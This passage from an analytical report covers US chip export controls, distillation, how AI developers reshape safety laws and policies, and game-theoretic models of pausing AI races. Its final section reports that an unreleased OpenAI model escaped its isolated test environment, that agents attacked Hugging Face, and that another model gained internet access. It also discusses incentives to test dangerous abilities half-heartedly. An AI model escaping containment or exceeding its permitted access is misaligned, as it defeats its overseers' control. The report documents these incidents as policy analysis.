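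These estimates depend on shipping data and inferences about who is using which data centre, which smugglers try to hide. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed there was "no evidence" of smuggling, but the guilty plea contradicts this. Prices are more independent evidence. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), a repost that relies on the South China Morning Post, puts the price of a B300 server in China at about 22 million yuan, or $3 million. Similar servers sell in the United States for $770,000 to $1.2 million. The existence of a quoted price and several resellers confirms that smuggled servers reach China, though it does not show how many.

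### Distillation

Chinese developers can also benefit from American compute without acquiring the chips, by distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. This costs much less than the original training, because the imitator pays for access to the answers and a much smaller amount of computing. Chip export rules do not cover the answers, so the main barrier is the model owner's terms of service, and violating those is usually a breach of contract rather than an export offence.

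OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Both companies based their claims on their own records, which outsiders cannot inspect, and Anthropic also campaigns for tighter chip controls. The number of exchanges does not show how much the Chinese models improved, and estimates of how far they would fall behind without American models to follow are disputed.

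Distillation weakens the chip controls mostly by narrowing the capability lead that comes from having more compute. It does little to help a company serve millions of users, because generating each answer still requires chips.

### China's countermoves

China has tried to replace American chips, discourage its companies from buying them, and restrict minerals that American industry needs. Each effort has produced some results, but none has replaced the supply of Nvidia's best chips.

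Huawei planned to ship 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, according to Introl. By specification, the 910C has about three quarters of an H100's TPP, so the planned shipments would equal roughly 450,000 H100s. The H200s that Chinese companies reportedly ordered would have supplied more than four times as much TPP. Chinese developers have also built their software on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and rewriting that software for another chip takes time and engineers.

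Beijing has nevertheless pushed its companies to buy Chinese chips. In August 2025 officials urged them to avoid the H20, citing security concerns, and in September they reportedly told the largest firms to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. Freedom Bunker reports that the technology giants are now moving much of their 2027 chip budgets to Huawei and the Chinese suppliers Enflame and T-Head. This is consistent with the $3 million servers, because Beijing has to create customers for the domestic industry it wants, while each developer would still rather have the better chip.

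Minerals have given China its most direct influence over American policy. In December 2024, one day after the United States extended its controls to high-speed memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used to make chips and weapons. In October 2025, just after the United States extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, China greatly widened its controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. In November 2025 both governments suspended their latest measures for a year. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) predicts that fear of Chinese retaliation will keep preventing Washington from fully committing to strict controls.

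### What the controls have cost

The best-documented costs fall on American chip companies. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge when its H20 chip lost its market in April 2025, and AMD took a charge of about $800 million on its own chip for China. The two charges total about $5.3 billion, or about 2.5 percent of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent on capital equipment in the third quarter of 2026.

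Nvidia also reported that it could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s in one quarter and expected to lose $8 billion of sales in the next. Adding this $10.5 billion to the write-offs would count some chips twice, because the written-off stock would have supplied part of those sales. The company's loss is also smaller than its lost revenue, because it saves the expense of making the chips and can use the factory capacity for other buyers. American demand has been strong enough to absorb what Nvidia makes.

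Compliance costs are harder to total. The bureau estimated that its January 2026 rule would bring 100 more licence applications a year and only 28.3 extra hours of paperwork. That estimate excludes the laboratory tests and the checks on remote users. The November rule runs to 132 pages and applies to data centre operators and their customers worldwide. It also disrupted investments already under way. Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal to lease capacity in Indonesia, and operators elsewhere in Southeast Asia began selling B300 systems to reduce their exposure, which caused a temporary glut outside China.

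Chinese buyers pay a premium of roughly $1.8 million to $2.2 million on each smuggled B300 server. Some of this is profit for resellers, and the rest pays for front companies, detours and confiscated shipments. Building a duplicate chip supply chain in China probably costs more. The third of China's state chip funds, set up in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. The controls account for only part of that, since Beijing was subsidising chip factories long before 2022 and the factories will also make chips for cars and phones.

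### The effect on Chinese compute

Rhodium Group compares the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese firms can use, including what they rent. In one scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent computing power through large American cloud firms. In the other, it strictly enforces the controls on rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows how many times larger the American total would be in each scenario.

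| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking stays weak | 2030, if it expands successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American cloud firms | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Without the stricter enforcement, the 2027 figure would be about 6 instead of 12. The Institute for Progress similarly estimates that a sixfold gap would become elevenfold if China lost the 46 percent of its compute that it rents abroad or smuggles. In practice the change would take longer, because chips already in China would keep running.

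The most common objection to the controls is that they push China to build its own chips sooner. On Rhodium's estimates, strict enforcement would not leave China better off in relative compute by 2030, even on the assumption least favourable to it, that strict enforcement guarantees the success of Chinese chipmaking and a looser policy guarantees that it stays weak. Total American compute would be five times larger than China's in 2030 under either policy, and strict enforcement would have kept the gap wider until then. The objection could still be right about the years after 2030, or if Chinese production grew faster than in Rhodium's optimistic case.

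### The case that the controls worked

Miller calls the original decision "prescient" and considers privileged access to chips an important reason American companies lead. The evidence for a real shortage in China is good. A company there pays two and a half to four times the American price for a smuggled B300 server, so each dollar buys 26 to 40 cents' worth of computing at American prices. This is a much heavier handicap than the 80 cents in the earlier contest example, though it applies only to smuggled servers. Resellers also told the South China Morning Post that supplies were short and deliveries slow, and one was offering the A100, a chip from 2020, as a substitute.

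The November rule seems to have had an effect within weeks. Zhipu had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but had not by early December, and Reuters reported that the restrictions could delay it until 2027. Developers miss release dates for many reasons, so the delay is weaker evidence than the prices. Supporters of the controls can also argue that the evasion of earlier years shows poor enforcement rather than a bad policy, because officials left the rental route open for three years after they knew how to write a rule against it.

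### The case that they did not

80,000 Hours estimates that, four years after the first rule, the best Chinese models were still only about six months behind the best American ones. If the controls were meant to keep China from building highly capable AI, they have not succeeded. Almost half of China's AI compute came from rental and smuggling, two channels the rules were supposed to close or later had to close. Redesigned chips added to the supply. Meanwhile, American companies lost sales, and the threat of being cut off gave Chinese companies a reason to support domestic suppliers they had previously ignored.

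Huang argues that controls should not be tightened further because China would stay dependent on American technology if it could buy it. That dependence would be useful only if Washington were prepared to cut off supply at some point, and each cut would encourage the self-reliance that Huang warns about. Chinese developers have also remained dependent on CUDA through four years of controls, as the prices they pay for Nvidia servers show.

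The six-month gap between American and Chinese models does not by itself show whether the controls have worked. Without them, Chinese developers might have caught up, or they might have been just as far behind. Distillation could also keep the gap in ability small even while the gap in compute widens. There is stronger evidence that the controls have made advanced computing scarcer and more expensive in China, which limits how many experiments a developer can run and how many users it can serve. They have done much less to stop Chinese developers from matching what American models could do half a year earlier.

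## How AI developers avoid or reshape the rules on them

AI developers also face rules where they sell, and they have more influence over those rules than Chinese chip buyers had over American export controls. A developer can keep a model outside a law's definitions or lobby lawmakers to change the law. It can also rewrite its own safety policy without outside approval.

### Which developers the laws cover

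The main laws on catastrophic risks from AI apply to developers based on how many arithmetic operations they use to train a model. American state laws also set a threshold for yearly revenue.

| Law | Training operations | Yearly revenue | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | No threshold | The European Commission can also designate smaller models |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million | The other two states copied much of it |
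| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | $500 million | Yearly independent audits |

In the three states, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. If its revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year, it has heavier duties, such as publishing its plan for managing catastrophic risks. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws apply to any developer whose models are available to people in those states. In the EU, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25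 operations must assess and reduce the model's risks, unless the developer persuades the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk.

A developer running 10,000 H100 chips at 35 percent of their top speed on 16-bit numbers would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations in about 33 days and the American threshold of 10^26 in eleven months. At the same speed per chip, the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 come to about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the EU threshold and 3.5 percent of the American one. DeepSeek then needed only a small amount of further training to turn V3 into R1, so a model can be near the frontier and far below all of these thresholds.

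### Ways round a training threshold

Developers can get under a computing threshold by distilling a large model into a smaller one. If a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and distils it into one that uses 10^25, the small model may keep much of the large one's ability, but its own total is a tenth of the American threshold. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, while California's had no explicit provision for them. Lawmakers then rewrote the New York law, and the final version, described in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, defines a frontier model by the 10^26 threshold.

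Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, leaves a smaller gap in the rules. California's law counts any later training by the developer, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. But a little well-chosen training can make a model much more capable, as R1 showed, and an outside company may do that training. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally hold that company responsible as a developer only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model.

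A developer can also use more computation when the model runs, which a training threshold does not count. If a model solves a hard problem in 5 percent of its attempts and a program can check each answer, 50 attempts will solve the problem 92 percent of the time.

The threshold may also come to cover too many models. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By then many of those models will be ordinary. A distilled model below the threshold could also be more dangerous than some above it. The Commission can partly address this by designating smaller models, but officials have to notice them first.

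There is no documented case of a developer deliberately keeping a model below one of these thresholds. It would be hard to detect, because most developers keep their training figures secret, whereas French firms that stopped at 49 employees had to report their staff numbers. The incentive is also weak. Redesigning a chip made it legal to sell, but staying below 10^26 operations mainly spares a developer some reporting, and a company that wants to lead would give up far more by training a smaller model. OpenAI has instead published a governance framework that it says explains how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code of practice.

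The revenue threshold has a clearer gap, because a start-up that raises billions from investors but sells nothing could train one of the most capable models in the world without taking on the heavier duties. New York's original law would have covered it once it had spent $100 million on computing for frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that lawmakers replaced this test with California's revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size. A first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes and $30 million in less than four hours, so even under the original fines, any deterrent effect must come mostly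 from bad publicity or the fear of stricter laws.

### Safety policies with competitors in mind

Several leading developers publish policies on which safeguards they will adopt as their models become more dangerous. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic set capability levels, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, and pledged not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause.

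In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause dangerous AI development. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It cites a collective action problem, arguing that if one careful developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

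In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act, and governments had moved slowly. The most demanding safeguards might also be impossible for one company, since researchers at RAND had judged the highest level of security for models "currently not possible".

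The new policy and OpenAI's both depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | What the company says it will do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All of Anthropic's close competitors have strong safeguards | Delay until its own are at least as good |
| One competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Try to match it, but not necessarily delay |
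| A competitor of OpenAI releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Consider lowering its own requirements |

Anthropic's clauses don't require it to delay in a close race with at least one careless or secretive rival, which is the most dangerous kind of race in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The second clause is also hard to trigger because it requires strong evidence about every close competitor. If there were six and each had an independent 80 percent chance of providing that evidence, all six would provide it with a probability of about 26 percent.

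OpenAI's clause works in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had really changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise overall risk. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. If every developer had such a clause, the others could lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

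The clause has some justification, because once anyone can download a model that helps make a weapon, strict limits on a second model prevent less harm. But every company can make this argument in turn, and each judges how much it adds to the total risk while it is losing customers to a less careful rival.

Critics of Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy disagree about how bad it was. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive", since Anthropic could have written the condition into the first version. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company has essentially given up on hard commitments, but prefers that it admit this openly rather than break them silently later.

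The timing fits both the suspicious and the charitable view. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". It rewrote the policy two weeks later. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. It may have been avoiding a promise that was about to bind it, or one it knew it could not keep. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, though this gives rivals much less assurance than a duty to pause would. The competitor clauses were still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

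Competition has also strengthened safety policies. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. Anthropic says its own policy made it build better filters against requests for help with biological weapons.

### Test scores as a target

Developers advertise their models with benchmark scores, which are results on standard sets of problems. A higher score attracts customers whether or not the model is better, so companies have a reason to raise scores even when doing so doesn't improve the model.

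One method is to report selectively. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, before it released Llama 4 in 2025. If a company can choose to publish only its best result, random error tends to inflate its score. For example, if 27 versions were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. The site's operators disputed parts of the study.

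A benchmark can also be flawed. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems and checks solutions with automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed to solve. It found that at least 82 of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A model that solved all 500 problems correctly might therefore score only 84 percent. A model that remembered the original fixes from its training data could score higher, because the tests were written around those fixes. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so high scores partly measured memory. OpenAI competes on such benchmarks and had an interest in which ones people trust, but the research institute Epoch AI also rated this one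 "Flawed" in September.

In tests for dangerous abilities, by contrast, a company gains from testing half-heartedly if a high score would oblige it to add costly safeguards or delay a release. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its safety tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, and that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It also extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. Anthropic judged the effect on risk to be minimal, and nothing suggests that it tested badly on purpose. The episode shows how much self-imposed rules depend on companies' own accounts of how well they complied.

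### Lobbying and delay

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The figures in their filings add up to only $5.8 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to accounting methods, since Nvidia reports under a tax-code definition of lobbying. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million.

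Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from work on AI across all industries in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. In *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, Oprysko (2026) reports more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. The two totals appear to use different definitions, so only the growth rate is reliable.

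The companies may be lobbying in response to each other or reacting separately to the same AI bills, of which Congress had at least 99. Not all of them want less regulation. OpenAI lobbied on antitrust protection for competitors that share information, and some forms of joint restraint would require that protection.

Changes to AI safety laws are easier to document than lobbying's influence on them. California's governor vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, then turned to a disclosure-based bill, drawing on an expert report that stressed transparency. New York lowered the fines and narrowed the definitions in its law during last-minute negotiations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*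 (2026).

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. An amending law moved their start from August 2026 to December 2027, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). More than forty European companies had asked for a two-year pause, but the technical standards that companies needed to prove compliance were also late. The postponement favours companies that had not prepared over those that had.

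### The contest for Congress

Two networks of super PACs, American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums, fought over AI policy in the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. The figures below come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (NDTV Profit, 2026) and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

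| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz (investors), Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president) | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Main success | Defeat of Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act | Election of Wiener and of Manny Rutinel, architect of Colorado's AI law |
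| Main failure | $4.8 million on a losing Senate candidate in South Carolina | $15 million on Bores |

Another count, by the tracker Tech Influence Watch, puts AI super PAC spending at $79 million, but it covers only House and Senate seats. The success rates are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway.

The two sides' spending seems to have cancelled out in the Bores race. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. He lost the primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the roughly $23 million spent probably made little difference to how the seat's holder will vote on AI. Leading the Future may have hoped to frighten other lawmakers. Instead the race mobilised its opponents, and Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation after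 protests from OpenAI's employees. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Spending of about $58 million a side is small for an industry of this size. In Tullock's model of a contest, two equal rivals each spend a quarter of what the prize is worth, so these sums would imply a prize of roughly $230 million. Anthropic earns that in less than two days, and the rules on AI are surely worth more to the companies. Donors may give so little because they doubt that more money would change the rules, or because each hopes that others will pay. Public opinion probably mattered more than donations in 2026, since two thirds of voters in an exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good.

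Blocking a law is easier than passing one, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. That helps Leading the Future stop federal safety rules, but it also makes it hard to pass the national law that would override state laws. A stalemate would leave the laws of California, New York and Illinois in force, which suits Public First better than Leading the Future.

### Lawful responses to uncertain rules

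Companies can reply that almost none of this is evasion in the ordinary sense, because lobbying is legal, a company may revise a policy it wrote voluntarily, and training thresholds were always a rough substitute for measuring danger. On the evidence above, they are right about the law. No court has found that a developer broke one of these thresholds, and customers and the public would want efficient models anyway.

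Some revisions also improved the rules. A developer that faces the same definitions in three states can spend its effort on safety instead of three sets of paperwork. The laws have also not become weaker with every round. New York kept its main transparency duties, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois then added audits that the other two states lack. Anthropic's rewrite introduced risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, which makes it easier for others to criticise the company's decisions.

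The reply is weakest where a revision removed a protection without an equivalent replacement. New York could have matched California's definitions and still covered distilled models and start-ups without revenue. Anthropic's reports may show that a model is dangerous, but the company no longer has to pause when they do, unless it has a clear lead or all its close rivals are being careful. That condition is reasonable for a company that cannot control its rivals, but it makes the pause Anthropic once promised to make alone depend largely on what other developers do and on what Anthropic can find out about them.

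## When rivals can hold each other to restraint

Anthropic's safety policy makes its pauses depend on what its competitors do. If competitors had similar policies and the companies could all see what the others were doing, they might hold one another to restraint without a regulator. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be "very hard" to get. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what coordination would take.

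### Punishing a breach

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each company gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race and 5 if it races alone. If they play once, both race. Suppose instead that they face the same choice every month, and that each holds back until the other races, then races forever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. A company that breaks the truce gains 2 in the first month and loses 2 in every later month. If it values next month's payoff at a fraction δ of the same payoff now, its later losses add up to 2δ/(1 − δ), which matches or exceeds the first month's gain when δ is at least one half.

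If the rival takes L months to notice a breach, the company collects the extra 2 for L months, and the truce holds only if δ^L is at least one half. With δ at 0.9, the truce holds if the rival notices within six months. But δ also has to account for the chance that the competition ends. If each month brings a 20 percent chance that one company pulls so far ahead that its rival's reply no longer matters, δ falls to 0.72 and the rival must notice within two months.

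Restraint without an enforcer requires rivals to see breaches, reply in time, and care enough about the future. They must also be willing to punish a breach by racing, which is easy here because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. But under a grim trigger, where a single breach ends restraint for good, a company could end the truce by mistaking a routine expansion for a breach. Anyone who believes, like Leopold Aschenbrenner, that a lead of a few months could become permanent will also doubt that any reply would come in time.

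### When stopping is permanent

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance their technology at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Advancing the frontier creates a risk, at any moment, of a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good. The risk comes from developing the technology, not using it, so once both firms stop, they can keep earning safely.

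If a firm's rival has just stopped at the same level, going on alone would make the firm's profit grow by some percentage a year but put all its future profit at risk. The firm should stop once the hazard is higher than that growth rate. Fudenberg and Koh show that this point is an upper limit on how far either firm goes. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and want to stop too. A joint stop is better for the firm than racing on, so neither firm passes the limit.

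The limit can still be far beyond what the firms would choose together. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's progress raises the value of its market by 30 percent a year, and pulling ahead of an equal rival initially raises its share of the market by another 50 percent a year. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows by 40 percent a year, compounded continuously.

| Stopping point | Years from the start | Chance of disaster by then |
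|---|---|---|
| Best joint stop | 1.0 | 22% |
| Earliest that the frontier can stop in equilibrium | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper limit | 3.5 | 78% |

The firms cannot both gain market share, so they would do best jointly to stop when the hazard passes 30 percent. Deciding alone, each firm also counts the share it could take from the other, so it continues until the hazard is higher. Seeing each other stop keeps the firms from racing forever, but they still race for longer than is best for them jointly.

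The result also depends on the danger ending when the firms stop. If existing systems remain dangerous, stopping does not remove the hazard a firm has already created, so only the increase in hazard counts against continuing. With a discount rate of 0.1 and a hazard rising by 0.1 a year, a firm whose profit grows by 30 percent a year would stop when the hazard is 0.1 but continue when it is 0.9. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

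### Detection lag and trust

The detection lag is the time it takes a party to learn that its rival has stopped racing or breached an agreement. During the lag, a firm that has stopped falls behind, and the danger continues because its rival is still advancing. If the lag is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, even though both firms would rather stop.

Suppose that while racing continues the hazard of disaster is 1 a year, which amounts to a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year. Suppose also that the discount rate is 0.1, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 50 percent a year, and its rival's progress lowers it by 25 percent. Racing forever is then worth about 1.2 times a firm's current yearly profit, and stopping together is worth 10 times. Perpetual racing is an equilibrium only if firms take more than 15 years on average to learn that a rival has stopped. This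 threshold is so high because the danger is extreme. With a hazard of 0.55 and a discount rate of 0.3, an average lag of two years is enough. If the lag is shorter, the firms do stop eventually, but each would like the other to stop first. The resulting delay shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

Lags do more harm when a firm doubts that its rival is willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that the rival will never stop, whatever happens. A willing firm can then stop on a date that both expect, wait past that date for proof that its rival has stopped, stop first and hope that its rival follows, or race forever. The table gives the value of each option, in multiples of current yearly profit, for a firm that sees a one in twelve chance that its rival is willing to stop, using the hazard of 1 and the discount rate of 0.1.

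| Average lag | Stop on the date | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race for ever | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 | Stopping together and racing are both equilibria |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 | Only racing |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.32 | 1.18 | A willing firm gains by stopping first |

Faster detection therefore first eliminates early stopping, then restores it. With a four-year lag, a firm that waits for proof risks disaster for a long time, so it does better to stop on the date. With a one-year lag, the risk of waiting is low enough that both firms wait, and neither stops early. Stopping first is still not worth the risk, because even a willing rival takes a year on average to notice. With a three-month lag, the rival responds soon enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

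In general, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is willing to stop. When this trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. When it is moderate, willing firms may stop immediately or race for ever, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, two willing firms are unlikely to race for ever. If the odds that a rival is willing are twice the threshold for high trust, the chance that both race for ever is at most one in four.

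Trust as low as a one in twelve chance is enough only because racing is almost worthless at such a high hazard. At a hazard of 0.55 and a discount rate of 0.3, a firm would stop first only if it put the chance above 31 percent, even if news travelled instantly. Better monitoring reduces the trust that rivals need, but they always need some.

### When companies can resume

Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that their upper limit fails if companies can restart after a pause, as AI companies can. Rivals could then sustain a longer race by threatening to resume, though the same threat could support an earlier stop. In a later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study pauses that can end. In their model, each of two firms chooses any speed from 0, a pause, to 1, the fastest possible, and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of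 safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed below 1. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Pacing means advancing at the same speed as the threshold.

Suppose both firms start at the threshold. Safety advances at speed 0.5, the discount rate is 0.3, and profits grow by a net 0.2 when both firms advance at full speed. Pacing halves that growth, so joint pacing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5 times current profit. Joint racing is worth 1/(0.3 + risk − 0.2) times current profit, if the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold.

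| Risk above the threshold | Joint pacing | Joint racing | Equilibria if own progress adds 0.4 to profit growth and the rival's takes away 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 0.15 | 5 | 4 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.25 | 5 | 2.9 | Pacing only |

A grim trigger, the threat to race forever once a rival breaks the truce, does not deter a firm when the risk is low. At a risk of 0.05, the threat fails because the firm prefers racing to the truce.

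Comparing 5 with 4 at a risk of 0.15 shows that pacing can be an equilibrium, but racing may be one too, since a firm cannot get the value of joint pacing by slowing down alone. Giving up one unit of capability shortens a firm's time above the threshold by up to two years, which saves up to 0.3 of accumulated risk. If both firms give up a unit, each loses only 0.2 of profit growth, so slowing together is worth it. A firm that gives up a unit alone loses 0.4, so it races if its rival does. If its own progress added only 0.25 and its rival's took away 0.05, net growth would still be 0.2, but a firm slowing alone would lose less than the 0.3 it could save, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

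Faster safety research also helps firms sustain joint pacing. If safety advanced at 0.8 instead of 0.5, joint pacing would be worth 7.1, and firms could sustain it even at a risk of 0.05.

### Hidden models

Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so rivals notice a breach late. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay between building a model and releasing it. A firm that secretly speeds up gains an advantage throughout the delay and keeps its lead after its rival notices and starts to race. For their worked example, they give a formula for the longest delay at which joint pacing is still an equilibrium.

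| Risk | Effect of own progress on profit growth | Effect of rival's progress | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | +0.4 | −0.2 | 3.1 years |
| 0.15 | +1.0 | −0.8 | 7 months |
| 0.11 | +0.4 | −0.2 | 6 months |

Secrecy does the most damage when companies take many customers from each other, or when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator with access to their research.

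In this model a shorter delay always makes pacing easier, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* faster news could at first make it harder. A firm in the earlier paper doubts that its rival will ever stop and cannot restart once it stops, so it wants proof before it acts. Firms in the later paper have no such doubts and can speed up again after slowing down. Washington and Beijing are probably more like the distrustful firms, while American companies that share staff, investors and evaluators are probably more like the trusting ones. Neither model uses data, and both have only two players.

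### What the companies did in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The letter cited "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The signatories were describing a situation in which nobody gains by slowing alone.

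In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for a slowdown, and the heads of three rival companies endorsed the call. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he favoured checkpoints at which a model that reached a given capability could advance only with evidence that it was safe. On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Neither the endorsements nor the accord set a common limit on the pace of development, so the companies had no shared standard for checking whether a rival was going too fast.

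Companies did pause training, but each for its own reasons. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety because an unreleased model had escaped its isolated test environment. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributes the pause to its agents' attack on the software site Hugging Face and to early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. In September another research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models.

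OpenAI decided on its own to end the September pause. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and barred internet access. It then resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A competitor that relied on its announcements would have believed for three weeks, twice the length of the pause, that training was still paused.

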